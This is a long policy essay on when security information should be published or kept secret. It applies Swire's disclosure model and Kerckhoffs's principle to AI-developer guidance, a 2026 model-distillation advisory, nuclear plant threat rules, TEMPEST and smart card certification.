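Peter Swire, a law professor who had been President Clinton's chief counsellor for privacy, included defenders when weighing whether to publish security information. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004), a message to a mailing list of security researchers, he compared the computer experts' cliché that "there is no security through obscurity" with the soldiers' cliché that "loose lips sink ships". Because both groups have long experience, he asked under what conditions each would be right.

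*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) starts by comparing how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Open-source programmers assume that attackers will learn little they couldn't find out anyway, while many defenders will read the code and fix it. Military planners assume that the enemy will learn a lot and that hardly anyone else can improve the plan. If a disclosure would help both sides a great deal, it makes sense to share the information with selected defenders. If it would help neither much, publishing makes little difference.

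Swire then asked when a hidden defence keeps its value. A covered pit on a forest path catches the first intruder, but it works less well once someone has climbed out and told his friends. The value of hiding depends on five things:

- how well the hidden feature works against a first attack
- how many attacks there will be
- how much an attacker learns from each one, which Swire labels L
- how freely attackers pass on what they learn
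- how far defenders can change the feature before the next attack

Secrecy helps most when a feature works well the first time and defenders can easily change it, and when attacks are rare and teach attackers little. Software with millions of users is close to the opposite case. Hackers can try a program thousands of times at home, post the results and count on many owners not installing the repair. Swire's model is only "semi-mathematical", as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) noted, since Swire rates the factors high or low without numbers. It helps sort cases, but officials could still disagree about the ratings.

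The same review cites surveillance as a case where secrecy helps the defender a great deal. Someone whose phone is tapped learns nothing about the tap from each call, so it can keep working for years. This explains much of the difference in outlook between the NSA, which does a lot of surveillance, and company computer security teams, which mostly run systems that strangers can probe repeatedly.

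Dave Aitel, founder of the security firm Immunity, objected to Swire's claim that computer and physical security have no logical or necessary difference. Aitel (2004) pointed out that you would notice if he stole your chair, but might not if he hacked you. His point weakens the analogy between computer and physical security more than it weakens Swire's model. A thief who copies an AI developer's model weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. Defenders who don't know about an attack have no reason to change anything before the next one, so a defence that looks easy to change may stay the same for years.

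Kerckhoffs's principle dates to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught in France, wrote that a military cipher should not depend on the secrecy of the system and should cause no trouble if the enemy captured it. Only the key, the short secret that users choose, has to stay hidden. In Swire's terms, a key is an ideal secret because users can replace it in minutes, whereas a new cipher design requires new equipment everywhere.

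An agency can follow the principle and still keep a design secret as an extra obstacle to attackers, but outsiders then have to trust that the system would remain secure if the design were exposed. They have to place similar trust in the NSA's unexplained choices in encryption standards.

Companies also have a competitive motive for secrecy. Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates what makes a system safer from what helps its owner win customers. An AI developer may call its training methods a security secret mainly to keep them from rivals, even if it also has sincere security concerns.

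### Three items of AI guidance

Swire's model leads to quite different results for three things that guidance for AI developers might contain: a network allowlist (a rule that lets a computer connect only to approved addresses), a technique used by a particular foreign hacking group, and the threshold at which a monitoring system raises an alarm. The ratings below are rough.

| | Network allowlist | Named group's technique | Alarm threshold |
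|---|---|---|---|
| Publication helps attackers | Little | Moderately, by showing the group what officials have noticed | A lot |
| Publication helps other defenders | A lot | A lot, while the group still uses it | Little |
| Attacker learns from each attempt | A lot, because the block is obvious | Little, if officials watch quietly | Little, if the alarm is silent |
| Who can change it, and how fast | Defenders, slowly | The attackers, fairly fast | Defenders, in minutes |
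| Sensible treatment | Publish | Share with likely targets, and publish when the source is safe | Keep the figure private, and publish how to choose one |

The advice to use an allowlist, which blocks connections to any address not on an approved list, is easy to justify publishing, and the agencies did publish it in their October 2026 practices for AI agents. A thief would discover the allowlist at the first blocked connection, so withholding the advice would mainly keep it from companies that haven't thought of it. The list itself is more sensitive, because an attacker would look for an approved service that could pass stolen data on. A company has good reason to keep its list private, but by Kerckhoffs's principle it should assume that a disloyal employee has a copy.

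Deciding whether to publish the group's technique is harder. The group already knows its own method, so it would mostly learn from publication that someone has noticed. It may then switch methods, and the agency would lose sight of what it is doing. But defenders could search their old records for the technique and find break-ins they missed, which general advice would not let them do. Because both sides gain a lot, the better choice under the model is to share the technique with selected defenders. This works poorly when the likely targets have no cleared staff, and agencies then have to choose between a tear line, open publication and silence.

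Agencies often choose to publish. For example, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) is a 36-page public advisory from the FBI, the NSA and the Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF), a US military unit. Officials who release such a document have presumably decided that warning every possible victim matters more than continuing to watch one group undisturbed.

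The alarm threshold should normally stay private. If a monitor alerts staff when an account sends more than 50 gigabytes out of the network in a day, a thief who knows the figure can send 45 gigabytes a day for a few weeks. Other companies would gain little from knowing the number, because their normal traffic is different. Like a cipher key, the threshold is easy to replace, but it is a much weaker secret, because a patient thief can stay far below any plausible figure.

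A standard threshold would not belong in a classified annex either. If fifty companies adopted the same secret number, one leak would expose all of them, and an attacker who worked it out at one company could use it at the others. A public method that lets each company choose and change its own threshold avoids this problem, and no one needs a clearance to use it.

### The September 2026 distillation advisory

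The NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* on 8 September 2026. The advisory accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on a huge scale. It is labelled TLP:CLEAR, which means that anyone may share it.

By then, half of the names were already public. OpenAI and Anthropic had said earlier in the year that Chinese firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax were distilling their models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), an April report on the White House's own accusation. A State Department cable then named the same three companies, as TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reported. Repeating those names in September revealed very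 little to the companies about American intelligence.

The advisory is surprisingly specific on some points. The agencies list the American models that each company distilled and what it wanted from them, such as Moonshot's use of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi-K3. They describe "transfer stations", grey-market services that relay requests to disguise their origin, and bulk purchases of premium subscriptions for teams of developers to share. NSA, CISA and FBI also judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of all this. The summary doesn't give the basis for that judgement, so a reader can't tell whether it comes from an intercepted message or from the reasonable guess that Beijing monitors its largest AI companies.

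American developers could tell from their own records who sent the requests, but not which Chinese model the answers later helped to train. That information must have come from somewhere else, perhaps published papers, similarities between the models' answers, or secret intelligence. If it came from intelligence, the agencies had good reason to be vague about it.

Withholding the evidence makes mistakes harder to sort out. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek took data from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of R1 and V3 and got the period wrong. Someone with the underlying reports could settle this quickly, but an outside reader can only see that the dates don't fit.

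The defensive advice fits what Swire's model would predict. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs such as uninterrupted use around the clock, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and groups of accounts that act together. The article gives no figures for these signs, so each developer has to decide how many days of uninterrupted use are suspicious.

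Developers may also quietly send suspected distillers to a weaker model, or vary the answers so that they make worse training data. Secrecy helps limit what distillers learn, because they learn something from a blocked account but may learn nothing from a slightly worse answer. Publishing the tactic partly gives it away, but according to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the distilling companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so they probably learned little from the advisory. Honest heavy users have more reason to worry, because they could receive worse answers without knowing that anyone suspects them.

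The agencies also urged model makers, cloud providers and services that resell access to share information with each other, because distillers spread their requests across companies to avoid being noticed by any one of them. The companies would need to share account details and exact request patterns, which nobody would put in a public document.

### Whether officials classify too much

Almost everyone who has officially studied the American system thinks officials classify too much, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. The Information Security Oversight Office reviewed 161 classified documents in fiscal 2024 and found errors or discrepancies in 34 per cent of them. The most common problem was a missing list of sources, which doesn't show that the contents should have been public, so the 34 per cent is not a rate of over-classification. The government-wide counts end in 2017 because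 the agencies' data were so poor, as Harper explains for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Appeals give better evidence. The interagency panel that hears challenges also rules on requests from the public for records that agencies have refused to declassify. It had decided on 1,195 documents since May 1996 and released information in most cases, according to *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions*, an older post by the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned against excessive secrecy. The group noted elsewhere that each release overruled one of the panel's own member agencies. These results show that agencies often defend secrets too long. They don't show that most new secrets are unnecessary, because people appeal only when they suspect that an agency is wrong, and many of the records are old.

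Congress acknowledged the problem of over-classification in the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which President Obama signed in October 2010 (Congressional Research Service, *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*). The Act told the inspectors general of agencies that classify information to evaluate their agencies' practices twice, by 2013 and by 2016. Over-classification remains a focus of the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President and Congress, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). The board is seeking the release of a 7,000-word summary of intelligence on al-Qaeda from the three years before the 2001 attacks. The 9/11 Commission wanted the summary published, but it was still classified more than two decades later.

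Incentives probably explain much of the over-classification. Officials may be investigated for releasing the wrong sentence but seldom face consequences for withholding a harmless one. Harper proposes financial penalties for leaders of agencies that habitually over-classify and awards for staff who successfully challenge a marking. Derivative classification spreads the original mistake, because every later author who uses the material has to copy its marking.

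Agencies do have reason to be cautious about what they publish. In July 2026, President Trump said that Bill Pulte, one of his officials, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a former official's warning that careless releases could ruin cyber exploits, damage relations with other countries and get people killed. Withholding too much is easier to correct than publishing too much, because an agency can seldom take back what it has released. The White House order allows officials to reclassify properly released information only if, among other conditions, they can recover it "without bringing undue attention" to it. That is close to impossible for a document that thousands of people have downloaded.

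This argument is strong for withholding the identity of a source but weak for withholding a general control that attackers could work out for themselves. It also leaves out the harm that delay can cause. A developer that loses its weights while a warning awaits approval can't get them back either, which is presumably why the tear-line directive allows only 24 hours when a threat is imminent.

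## A public requirement with a secret threat: nuclear plants and federal buildings

American nuclear power plants have a much clearer legal duty than AI developers do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, requires each plant to be able to defeat a particular kind of attacker. The agency publishes a general description of this attacker but restricts details such as the size of the attacking group and its weapons, because attackers who knew the size could bring more people.

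The official description of the threat is called the design basis threat. A security team builds its defences to withstand it, much as an engineer builds a bridge to carry a stated load, but worse attacks are possible.

### What the public rule tells an outsider

The published rule, in the eCFR, requires plants to prepare for "a determined violent external assault, attack by stealth, or deceptive actions" by one group or several, through one entry point or many. It assumes the attackers are well trained, possibly with military training, know which equipment to destroy and are "willing to kill or be killed". The current version also covers boats, boat bombs and cyber attacks. The rule therefore shows that a plant on a river has to guard the river, but it does not give the size of the bomb that the plant's barriers must stop.

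The NRC wrote the first version in 1977, on its own initiative, and covered only saboteurs with hand-held weapons and perhaps inside help. It added vehicle bombs in 1994, after the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center and an intrusion at a nuclear plant. After September 2001 it tightened its requirements through unpublished orders. The NRC (2005) then proposed a general rule that would apply the requirements of the April 2003 orders to both existing and future plants, and finished it in 2007.

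Under a limit dating from 1967, plants need not defend against an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. NRC officials told auditors that the agency had been thinking of a Cuban attack on a reactor in Florida, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). The NRC has not used this limit to excuse plants from defending against terrorist groups. It relies instead on the looser principle that the threat should include only what a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against.

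### Safeguards Information

Most of the secret part of the threat description is Safeguards Information. A plant's security manager can read it without a clearance if her job requires it and she passes a background check that includes fingerprinting. Some details on theft of weapons-usable material are classified, but they concern two fuel factories, in Virginia and Tennessee, rather than power plants.

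Although the information is unclassified, plants may store it only on computers that are not connected to a network, and may discuss it by phone only on NRC-approved equipment. In *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, the NRC acknowledged that it had historically expected people to treat the material "more like classified information". The proposal would let staff discuss it over commercial systems with government-standard encryption and view it on networked computers that don't keep a copy.

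The agency said it made the change because companies designing new reactors want to build security into the walls and pipes, so their engineers need the threat description while drawing the plans. Requiring the description to stay on one isolated computer was tolerable when only a few guard supervisors needed it, but it is inconvenient for a design office.

### From intelligence report to site plan

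The NRC does not collect intelligence. Its threat analysts read other agencies' reports and databases, use a screening tool to judge which terrorist capabilities described there are relevant to nuclear plants, and review the threat twice a year. For example, they based the maximum number of attackers in the 2003 version partly on the size of terrorist cells around the world. The agency also judged that several cells like those of September 2001 would not all attack the same plant.

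The NRC's analysts recommend changes, but its commissioners decide what the threat will include. The agency then sends the restricted details to the plants. Each plant writes a security plan explaining how it would defeat that threat on its own site, which the NRC must approve. After the NRC revised the threat in April 2003, plants had until 29 October 2004 to write new plans and finish the improvements in them. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, put the cost of all security improvements since September 2001 at over $1.2 billion.

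Public regulations give the plans some common features. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes three zones at each plant: an outer buffer, a "protected area" that only some employees and monitored visitors may enter, and a "vital area" with further barriers. Inside these zones the guards protect "target sets". A target set is a minimal combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably lead to serious damage to the reactor core or the spent fuel. If any one of a reactor's three pumps can cool it, attackers must disable all three, so guards can prevent the damage by protecting one pump.

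### The mock attacks

The NRC tests the plans with force-on-force inspections, in which a mock adversary force attacks the plant. It has run them since 1991. Before September 2001, the interval between inspections was eight years. A 2005 law requires an evaluation at least once every three years and requires the exercises to simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable".

Inspectors start by walking the site, studying the guards' positions and rehearsing attacks on a model of the plant. With help from members of the U.S. Special Operations Command, they then write scenarios aimed at suspected weak points. During the exercise, the attackers try to reach a target set and simulate destroying it, while guards try to stop them. Electronic equipment stands in for gunfire and explosives. A second shift of guards protects the plant during the exercise, so managers know in advance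 that it is coming.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* has the latest annual figures, for 2025. The NRC carried out 18 of these inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a fuel factory, and completed 33 exercises. It cancelled three more, two because of bad weather and one because of that autumn's government shutdown.

| Result | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
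|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the approved plan successfully | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of a target set but not all of it | 1 |
| Ineffective | The plant did not show that it could carry out its plan effectively | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise too much to judge it | 0 |

Ineffective exercises are rare, with eight from 2018 to 2025 and never more than two in a year. After one, the plant promptly takes any temporary measures needed and then works out a lasting repair. The NRC also records a "Green" finding against the plant, the lowest of its four grades. The NRC leaves the details of which plants failed and how out of the public report and puts them in a separate, unpublished enclosure. The law requires both classified and unclassified versions of the report.

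These results are good evidence that most plants can carry out their plans against the mock attackers the NRC sends, but weaker evidence that a plant could stop a real attack, because that depends on whether the secret description of the threat is realistic. An agency could get the same public result, thirty effective exercises out of thirty-three, by making the attackers stronger and the guards better, or by leaving the most difficult weapons out of the description.

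Exercises have practical flaws too. GAO auditors watched three of these inspections for their 2006 report. They considered one plant's ability to defend itself "at best questionable". They also saw a lapse in keeping a planned scenario secret, which may have improved the guards' performance.

### The dispute over the 2003 threat

The main public evidence on how the NRC writes the secret part comes from the same GAO report. The auditors interviewed officials and three of the four commissioners who had served at the time, and compared the analysts' original recommendations with the final 2003 version. They found the process "generally logical and well defined", but some weapons in the recommendations were missing from the final version.

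The analysts had shown a draft to the nuclear industry and others. Industry representatives objected to certain weapons, arguing that defending against them would be too expensive, or that only an enemy state would have them, which would make defending against them the government's job. After these meetings, the analysts decided not to recommend including some of these weapons. NRC officials told GAO that the analysts had changed their minds because of further study of the intelligence and of how reasonable the necessary defences were. GAO criticised the process because it "created the appearance" that industry's view of what was affordable had influenced a judgement about terrorists, though GAO did not claim to have disproved the officials' explanation.

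The commissioners then removed two more weapons that their analysts thought attackers could plausibly use against an American plant. The auditors accepted that commissioners may consider what a private security force can handle, but found no written criteria for deciding what that is. Officials replied, correctly, that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion, though criteria are largely meant to do that.

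Danielle Brian of the watchdog group POGO took a harsher view, saying in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* that the report confirmed the industry's "inappropriate influence" on the threat. The NRC did change its procedure. According to GAO, the analysts now give senior managers an initial assessment before anyone asks the industry for its opinion, and another branch evaluates the industry's comments first.

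That is a sensible repair because it separates what terrorists can do from how much of it a company should have to stop, two questions that had been mixed up. Industry has useful knowledge about the second question but little to offer on the first. Consulting only industry about the second still favours industry. People who live near a plant also have an interest in the answer, and they can't comment on a list of weapons they aren't allowed to see. GAO had to leave details out of its public report and put them in a classified version. It noted that secrecy also made it difficult for the NRC to reassure people about security at the plants.

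### Public Citizen v. NRC

Opponents took the NRC to court twice. In the first case, the advocacy group Public Citizen and a Californian group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, argued that the agency had unlawfully revised the threat without public rulemaking. The court never decided this, because the NRC agreed to hold a public rulemaking, which made the case moot. The suit still gave the public a chance to comment on the kinds of attack that the general rule would cover.

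The second case challenged the resulting rule, issued in 2007, for leaving out attacks from the air. Congress had told the NRC in 2005 to consider such attacks among twelve factors, and the rule included most of the others. The challengers, now joined by the state of New York, wanted plants to prepare for a hijacked airliner. One proposal was "beamhenge", a shield of steel beams, cables and netting around the most important structures.

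The NRC gave two reasons for refusing, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). It said that other federal agencies were responsible for stopping an aircraft, and that plants had already taken measures under the secret orders that would limit the damage if one hit. The NRC's studies of a few plants had found that an impact was unlikely to both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. Other studies had found that an aircraft could, in the worst case, lead to a meltdown, though only after several further failures.

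The three-judge panel rejected the challenge, with one judge dissenting in part. By law, the NRC must ensure "adequate protection" of the public. The court held that this does not mean absolute protection or require a plant to be able to stop every conceivable attack, Courthouse News reported. Congress had only told the agency to consider air attacks, which it had done.

The case shows what outsiders can and cannot challenge when a rule is public but the threat behind it is secret. The challengers could argue about aircraft because the rule lists the kinds of attack it covers, and aircraft are not among them. In its brief, Public Citizen also attacked the principle that limits the threat to what private guards can reasonably handle, which affects the size of the attacking force. But outsiders can argue about that principle only in general terms, because the number of attackers is secret and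 the arguments would be very different if it were ten rather than forty.

### What changed in 2026

The NRC is now giving plants a larger part in their own tests. A February staff paper, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), proposed letting plants write the attack scenarios. The agency would still choose the target sets, the direction of attack and the features of the threat to test, and would have to approve the finished scenarios. The staff also wanted to drop the words "effective" and "ineffective" because those labels encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and arguments over scenarios. A failed exercise would no longer count as a finding against the plant, but the plant would still have to correct any weaknesses it revealed.

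The commissioners agreed in April and went further. Under NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the NRC will still run one exercise at each plant in the current three-year cycle and inspect another that the plant runs itself. After the cycle ends in 2028, the NRC's role will be limited to observing one exercise run by the plant. The agency will also move away from supplying the mock attackers and the laser equipment. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News (*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026) that the agency would still pick the target and that plants' knowledge of their own buildings would make the exercises more realistic.

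He has a point about realism, because the people who work at a plant know its weak points best. But they also have a reason not to reveal them. The 2005 law requires the NRC to reduce any conflict of interest that could influence an exercise, and NRC staff admitted that oversight might now look less independent.

The staff paper also reopened the dispute about industry influence. The staff plan to adopt a scoring system that limits how many features of the threat a single exercise may include, so that scenarios stay reasonable for private guards. The industry is developing the system from an Energy Department model, and NRC staff will evaluate it before use. Companies commented in 2003 on which weapons belonged in the secret threat, and they are now drafting the method for deciding how much of that threat a plant must face at one time. The full threat remains the legal requirement, but guards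 naturally train for the attack they expect to be tested on.

The public will also learn less. The staff noted that the annual report to Congress would need a new format because there would be no formal outcomes to count. The thirty effective exercises of 2025 may be among the last reported to the public.

The June proposal would reduce the public part in another way. Current rules require at least ten armed responders at a plant, one of the few exact numbers an outsider can look up. The NRC wants to drop this minimum and let each plant work out how many it needs. That number would appear in the plant's security plan, which is Safeguards Information. Plants could rely entirely on the police or other outside forces if the commissioners approved in advance. The proposal would also replace the goal of preventing serious core damage with a limit on the radiation released, and cut tactical drills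 from four a year to two.

The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over thirty years. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in an NRC announcement (2026) that the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". Edwin Lyman, quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), called the proposal a "throwback" to the complacency before September 2001. He argued that it would allow radioactive releases larger than the one from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and that police officers with other duties are a poor substitute for trained guards.

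There is a good case for judging plants by results instead of by their number of guards, since a well-designed new reactor may need fewer. But this approach depends more on strict testing. An inspector can check a required number of guards by counting them, but mock attacks are the main way to find out whether the guards are good enough, and the NRC is reducing its control over those attacks at the same time.

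### Federal office buildings

Security standards for federal office buildings are similarly split into public and restricted parts. After a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, President Clinton created the Interagency Security Committee to set security standards for the government's civilian buildings. The committee's main standard is public. Officials give each building a security level from I to V, with higher levels calling for more protection. The level depends on the building's size, the number of people in it, the importance of the work done there, its value as a symbol and the threats to the agencies inside.

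Two important appendices are not public. One is a design basis threat report, which describes possible events, such as a vehicle bomb or an armed attacker, and how likely and serious each is. The other lists the countermeasures for each level of protection. Neither is classified, but the committee marks them for official use and gives them only to people who need them.

The public part is more useful for federal buildings than for nuclear plants because it describes how to make a decision. A state government or private landlord could copy the method and supply its own list of threats. Hiding the countermeasures is harder to justify than hiding the threat, because visitors can see the bollards and X-ray machines. However, a complete list would show an attacker what a building at a given security level is likely to lack.

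The duty is also weaker for federal buildings. A committee of the agencies that occupy a building votes on whether to pay for the recommended measures, and it may accept a risk instead if it records the decision. No regulator has a power like the NRC's to order a plant to shut down. A nuclear plant that cannot defend against its specified threat is breaking its licence conditions, while a federal building may fall short because its tenants preferred to spend the money on something else.

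### A public recommendation with national secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, publishes recommendations for protecting nuclear material and plants in a document known as INFCIRC/225. It advises each state to base its requirements on its own assessment of the threat, and to write a design basis threat for the most dangerous material and plants. The IAEA also publishes guidance on how to write one, but each state decides the contents and normally keeps them secret.

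The arrangement suits countries that would never share their intelligence. Finland and Pakistan can follow the same recommendations while preparing for different attackers, without telling each other what they expect. The recommendations are not binding on their own, but become so through national laws or through supply agreements in which the exporting country requires them. A separate treaty on the physical protection of nuclear material binds its members and includes the principle that states should base protection on their current evaluation of the threat.

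Other countries have little chance of checking the result. A state can invite IAEA experts to review its arrangements, but it does not have to, and it decides whether to publish their report. A government that defined an unrealistically weak threat could still comply with every public recommendation, and its neighbours might not find out.

### The conditions behind the nuclear arrangement

Nuclear plants are unusually well suited to a public requirement to defend against a secret threat, partly because there are so few of them. The NRC oversees 95 reactors at about 55 plants. It knows every operator, can check the background of everyone who needs the details, and can send updates to all of them. The licence matters just as much, because owners accept the secret requirement as a condition of running a reactor and the agency doesn't have to persuade them to read it.

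The duty is also specific enough that a plant's managers can tell when they have done enough and when the government has to take over, because the plant must stop a specified attacker from causing a specified result. The mock attack then shows the plant and the NRC whether the defenses work, though the public gets only a summary. The exercise can reveal gaps in the plant's plan to its guards without anyone having to publish the attacker's weapons.

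Not all of a plant's defences need to be secret. The NRC and the industry have each published a template for cybersecurity plans, with 147 technical, operational and management controls. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026), 54 of the 55 operating plants used the industry's version. Plants still find these controls hard to follow, since cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. But publishing the controls has made it easy for plants to share one approach, and vendors can read them too.

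There are also few frontier AI developers, perhaps fewer than there are companies that run reactors. But no licence obliges them to defend against a secretly defined threat, and section 6601 calls for NSA guidance without setting a level of protection that companies must reach. Nobody stages official mock thefts of model weights, although the joint exercises offered in NSPM-11 could develop into something similar.

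The larger difficulty is that the attackers differ. The nuclear threat description concentrates on attackers who are not states, and the law leaves defense against enemy governments to the armed forces. Section 6601 concerns only foreign states. A design basis threat for AI developers would have to specify how much of a foreign intelligence service's effort a private company can reasonably be expected to resist, and what the government would do about the rest. H.R. 3919's clauses on government involvement, which section 6601 left out, would have begun to address this.

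## A public label with a secret test: electronic emanations, smart cards and frontier AI models

A nuclear plant's managers can read the restricted description of the attacker they must defeat, but in some other programmes the people who rely on a security test may not see what it consists of. A laboratory or agency examines a product against wholly or partly secret criteria, and the buyer gets a grade. The United States has long run such a programme for equipment that leaks radio signals, and European governments run a more open one for smart cards. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a secret test for AI models that are good at hacking, though the public does not get the grade either.

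### TEMPEST

Whenever the current in a wire changes, the wire acts as a small antenna. If the changes follow the data, as they do in a keyboard or a monitor cable, someone with a good receiver can sometimes recover the data from a distance. TEMPEST is the US government's name for studying and preventing this.

*TEMPEST: A Signal Problem*, an NSA history from 1972 that the agency released in 2007, traces the discovery of these emanations to 1943. An engineer at Bell Telephone was testing an encryption machine for teletypes when he noticed that an oscilloscope across the laboratory jumped each time the machine worked. The Army doubted that this mattered, so Bell put engineers in a building across the street from an Army code centre in Manhattan, about 80 feet away. They recorded signals for an hour and within a few hours had recovered about three quarters of the text. They could do this without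 breaking the cipher because the machine's signals carried the message in unencrypted form.

The NSA's test standard covers this kind of signal, called a compromising emanation. Engineers put a machine in a shielded room, run known data through it and search a wide range of frequencies for any signal that varies with the data. An ordinary interference test measures only how much energy a device gives off, while a TEMPEST test also checks whether the energy carries information and limits how strong such a signal may be.

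Those limits are classified. A published limit would show roughly how weak a signal the United States thinks an eavesdropper can use, and the NSA's best evidence of that is presumably what its own eavesdroppers can do. Publishing the limit would also let an adversary build equipment that radiates just below it.

The grades are public. Level I equipment is for places where an attacker could get almost next to it, Level II is for places where the attacker would be about 20 metres away, and Level III about 100 metres. NATO has equivalent levels called A, B and C. A government office may not need certified equipment if it controls enough of the surrounding land, since signals weaken with distance and when they pass through walls.

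A manufacturer needs a facility clearance and a place to keep classified documents before it can see the emission limits. Its engineers then design a product to meet them, often by enclosing an ordinary commercial computer in metal, filtering its power line and replacing copper data cables with optical fibre. They test the product using approved methods, and the NSA certifies it and lists it publicly.

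A buyer without a clearance can learn a product's name, maker and level from the list. She cannot find out how far its emanations fall below the limit, so she cannot tell which of two Level I computers emits less. A laboratory could measure her own computer's emanations, but she would have no official figure to compare them with. If she replaces the monitor cable with a longer one, she may undo the protection and have no way of knowing. After a public records request, the NSA released a redacted copy of its 1992 test standard with the limits blacked out.

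This matters little to the programme's main customers, because government agencies have cleared specialists who can read the standard and tell an office what to buy, but banks and law firms have no such specialists.

Researchers outside government later worked out much of the subject for themselves. In 1985 Wim van Eck, a Dutch engineer, showed that he could reproduce the picture on a computer screen from hundreds of metres away with a television set and a little cheap equipment. In 1998 Markus Kuhn and Ross Anderson of Cambridge University published a partial defence, screen fonts without the fine detail that radiates most strongly. These leave an eavesdropper very little to see, though the letters look slightly softer to the user. Kuhn later read text from a laptop's flat screen about ten metres away, with other offices in between. In 2009 Martin Vuagnoux and Sylvain Pasini, in Switzerland,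 recovered most keystrokes from wired keyboards at up to 20 metres. In 2024 a Uruguayan group used machine learning to make text stolen from monitor cables much easier to read.

In *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* (2005), Kuhn argued that the ordinary rules on radio interference are useless for preventing eavesdropping, and that civilian makers and users need an open standard based on published criteria. He proposed limits based on public estimates of an eavesdropper's antenna, the background noise and the loss through walls. So it is possible to write a usable standard without the NSA's figures, though nobody without access to those figures can say whether Kuhn's limits are stricter or looser than the NSA's.

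Secrecy did not stop outsiders from learning how to spy on electronic emanations, but for decades it denied civilian defenders a standard to test their equipment against. The harm was probably modest, because publicly known thefts by this method are very rare, and a criminal who wants a law firm's files has much easier ways to get them.

### Smart card ratings

Smart cards are the small chips in bank cards, passports and phones' SIM cards. Their makers have to assume that a thief can take the card to a laboratory, dissolve the packaging, measure its power use or fire a laser at it. European certification covers these attacks with a public scoring system and a confidential list of attack methods.

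The maker first writes down what the chip is supposed to protect. A government-licensed laboratory then spends months attacking the chip, and a national certification body, such as Germany's BSI or France's ANSSI, checks the laboratory's work. The certificate, a summary report and a shortened version of the maker's claims are public, but the laboratory's detailed report is not.

The scoring rules are in a public document, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*, written by a group of laboratories, vendors and certification bodies. The same group shares a separate catalogue of attack methods only with its members. Outsiders can read about the broad kinds of attack, but the catalogue has the detail a laboratory needs to carry them out and rate them consistently.

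Under the scoring rules, the laboratory gives an attack points for everything the attacker needs, so harder attacks score higher. It scores each attack twice, once for finding it and once for repeating it on another card by following written instructions. To earn the highest grade of resistance, a chip must have no practical attack that scores below 31 points.

In this invented example, a laboratory recovers a secret key by measuring how much power a card uses while it encrypts. The points follow recent editions of the public table. The last two columns show the same attack after the maker has added random noise to the chip's power use and guarded its design documents more closely.

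| What the attacker needs | Finding it, first version | Repeating it, first version | Finding it, after redesign | Repeating it, after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a week: 4 | Over a month: 5 | Under a month: 6 |
| Skill | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 | Expert: 5 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | Restricted: 2 | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 4 | Public: 0 |
| Number of cards | Under ten: 0 | Under ten: 0 | Under ten: 0 | Under ten: 0 |
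| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Test cards with known secrets | None: 0 | Not scored | None: 0 | Not scored |
| Total | 13 | 10 | 17 | 14 |

The first version scores 23, which puts it in the second-lowest of the four grades of resistance. The redesigned card scores 31, just enough for the highest grade.

Four of those 31 points come from the attacker's need for sensitive design documents. If the documents leaked, the score would drop to 27 and the card would lose its top grade. Relying on secret designs at all goes against Kerckhoffs's principle, but the scoring at least shows how much of the protection depends on them.

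An outsider can follow the arithmetic and dispute the categories, but cannot tell which attacks the laboratory tried, and testing can only reveal weaknesses to attacks that somebody thought of. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that certified Infineon chips had been generating weak encryption keys for years. They discovered this by studying the chips' public keys, without seeing the design. Estonia had to fix about 750,000 national identity cards. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French firm NinjaLab extracted a key from another Infineon chip with about €11,000 of equipment. By his count, the flaw had gone undetected for 14 years, through some 80 evaluations at the highest level.

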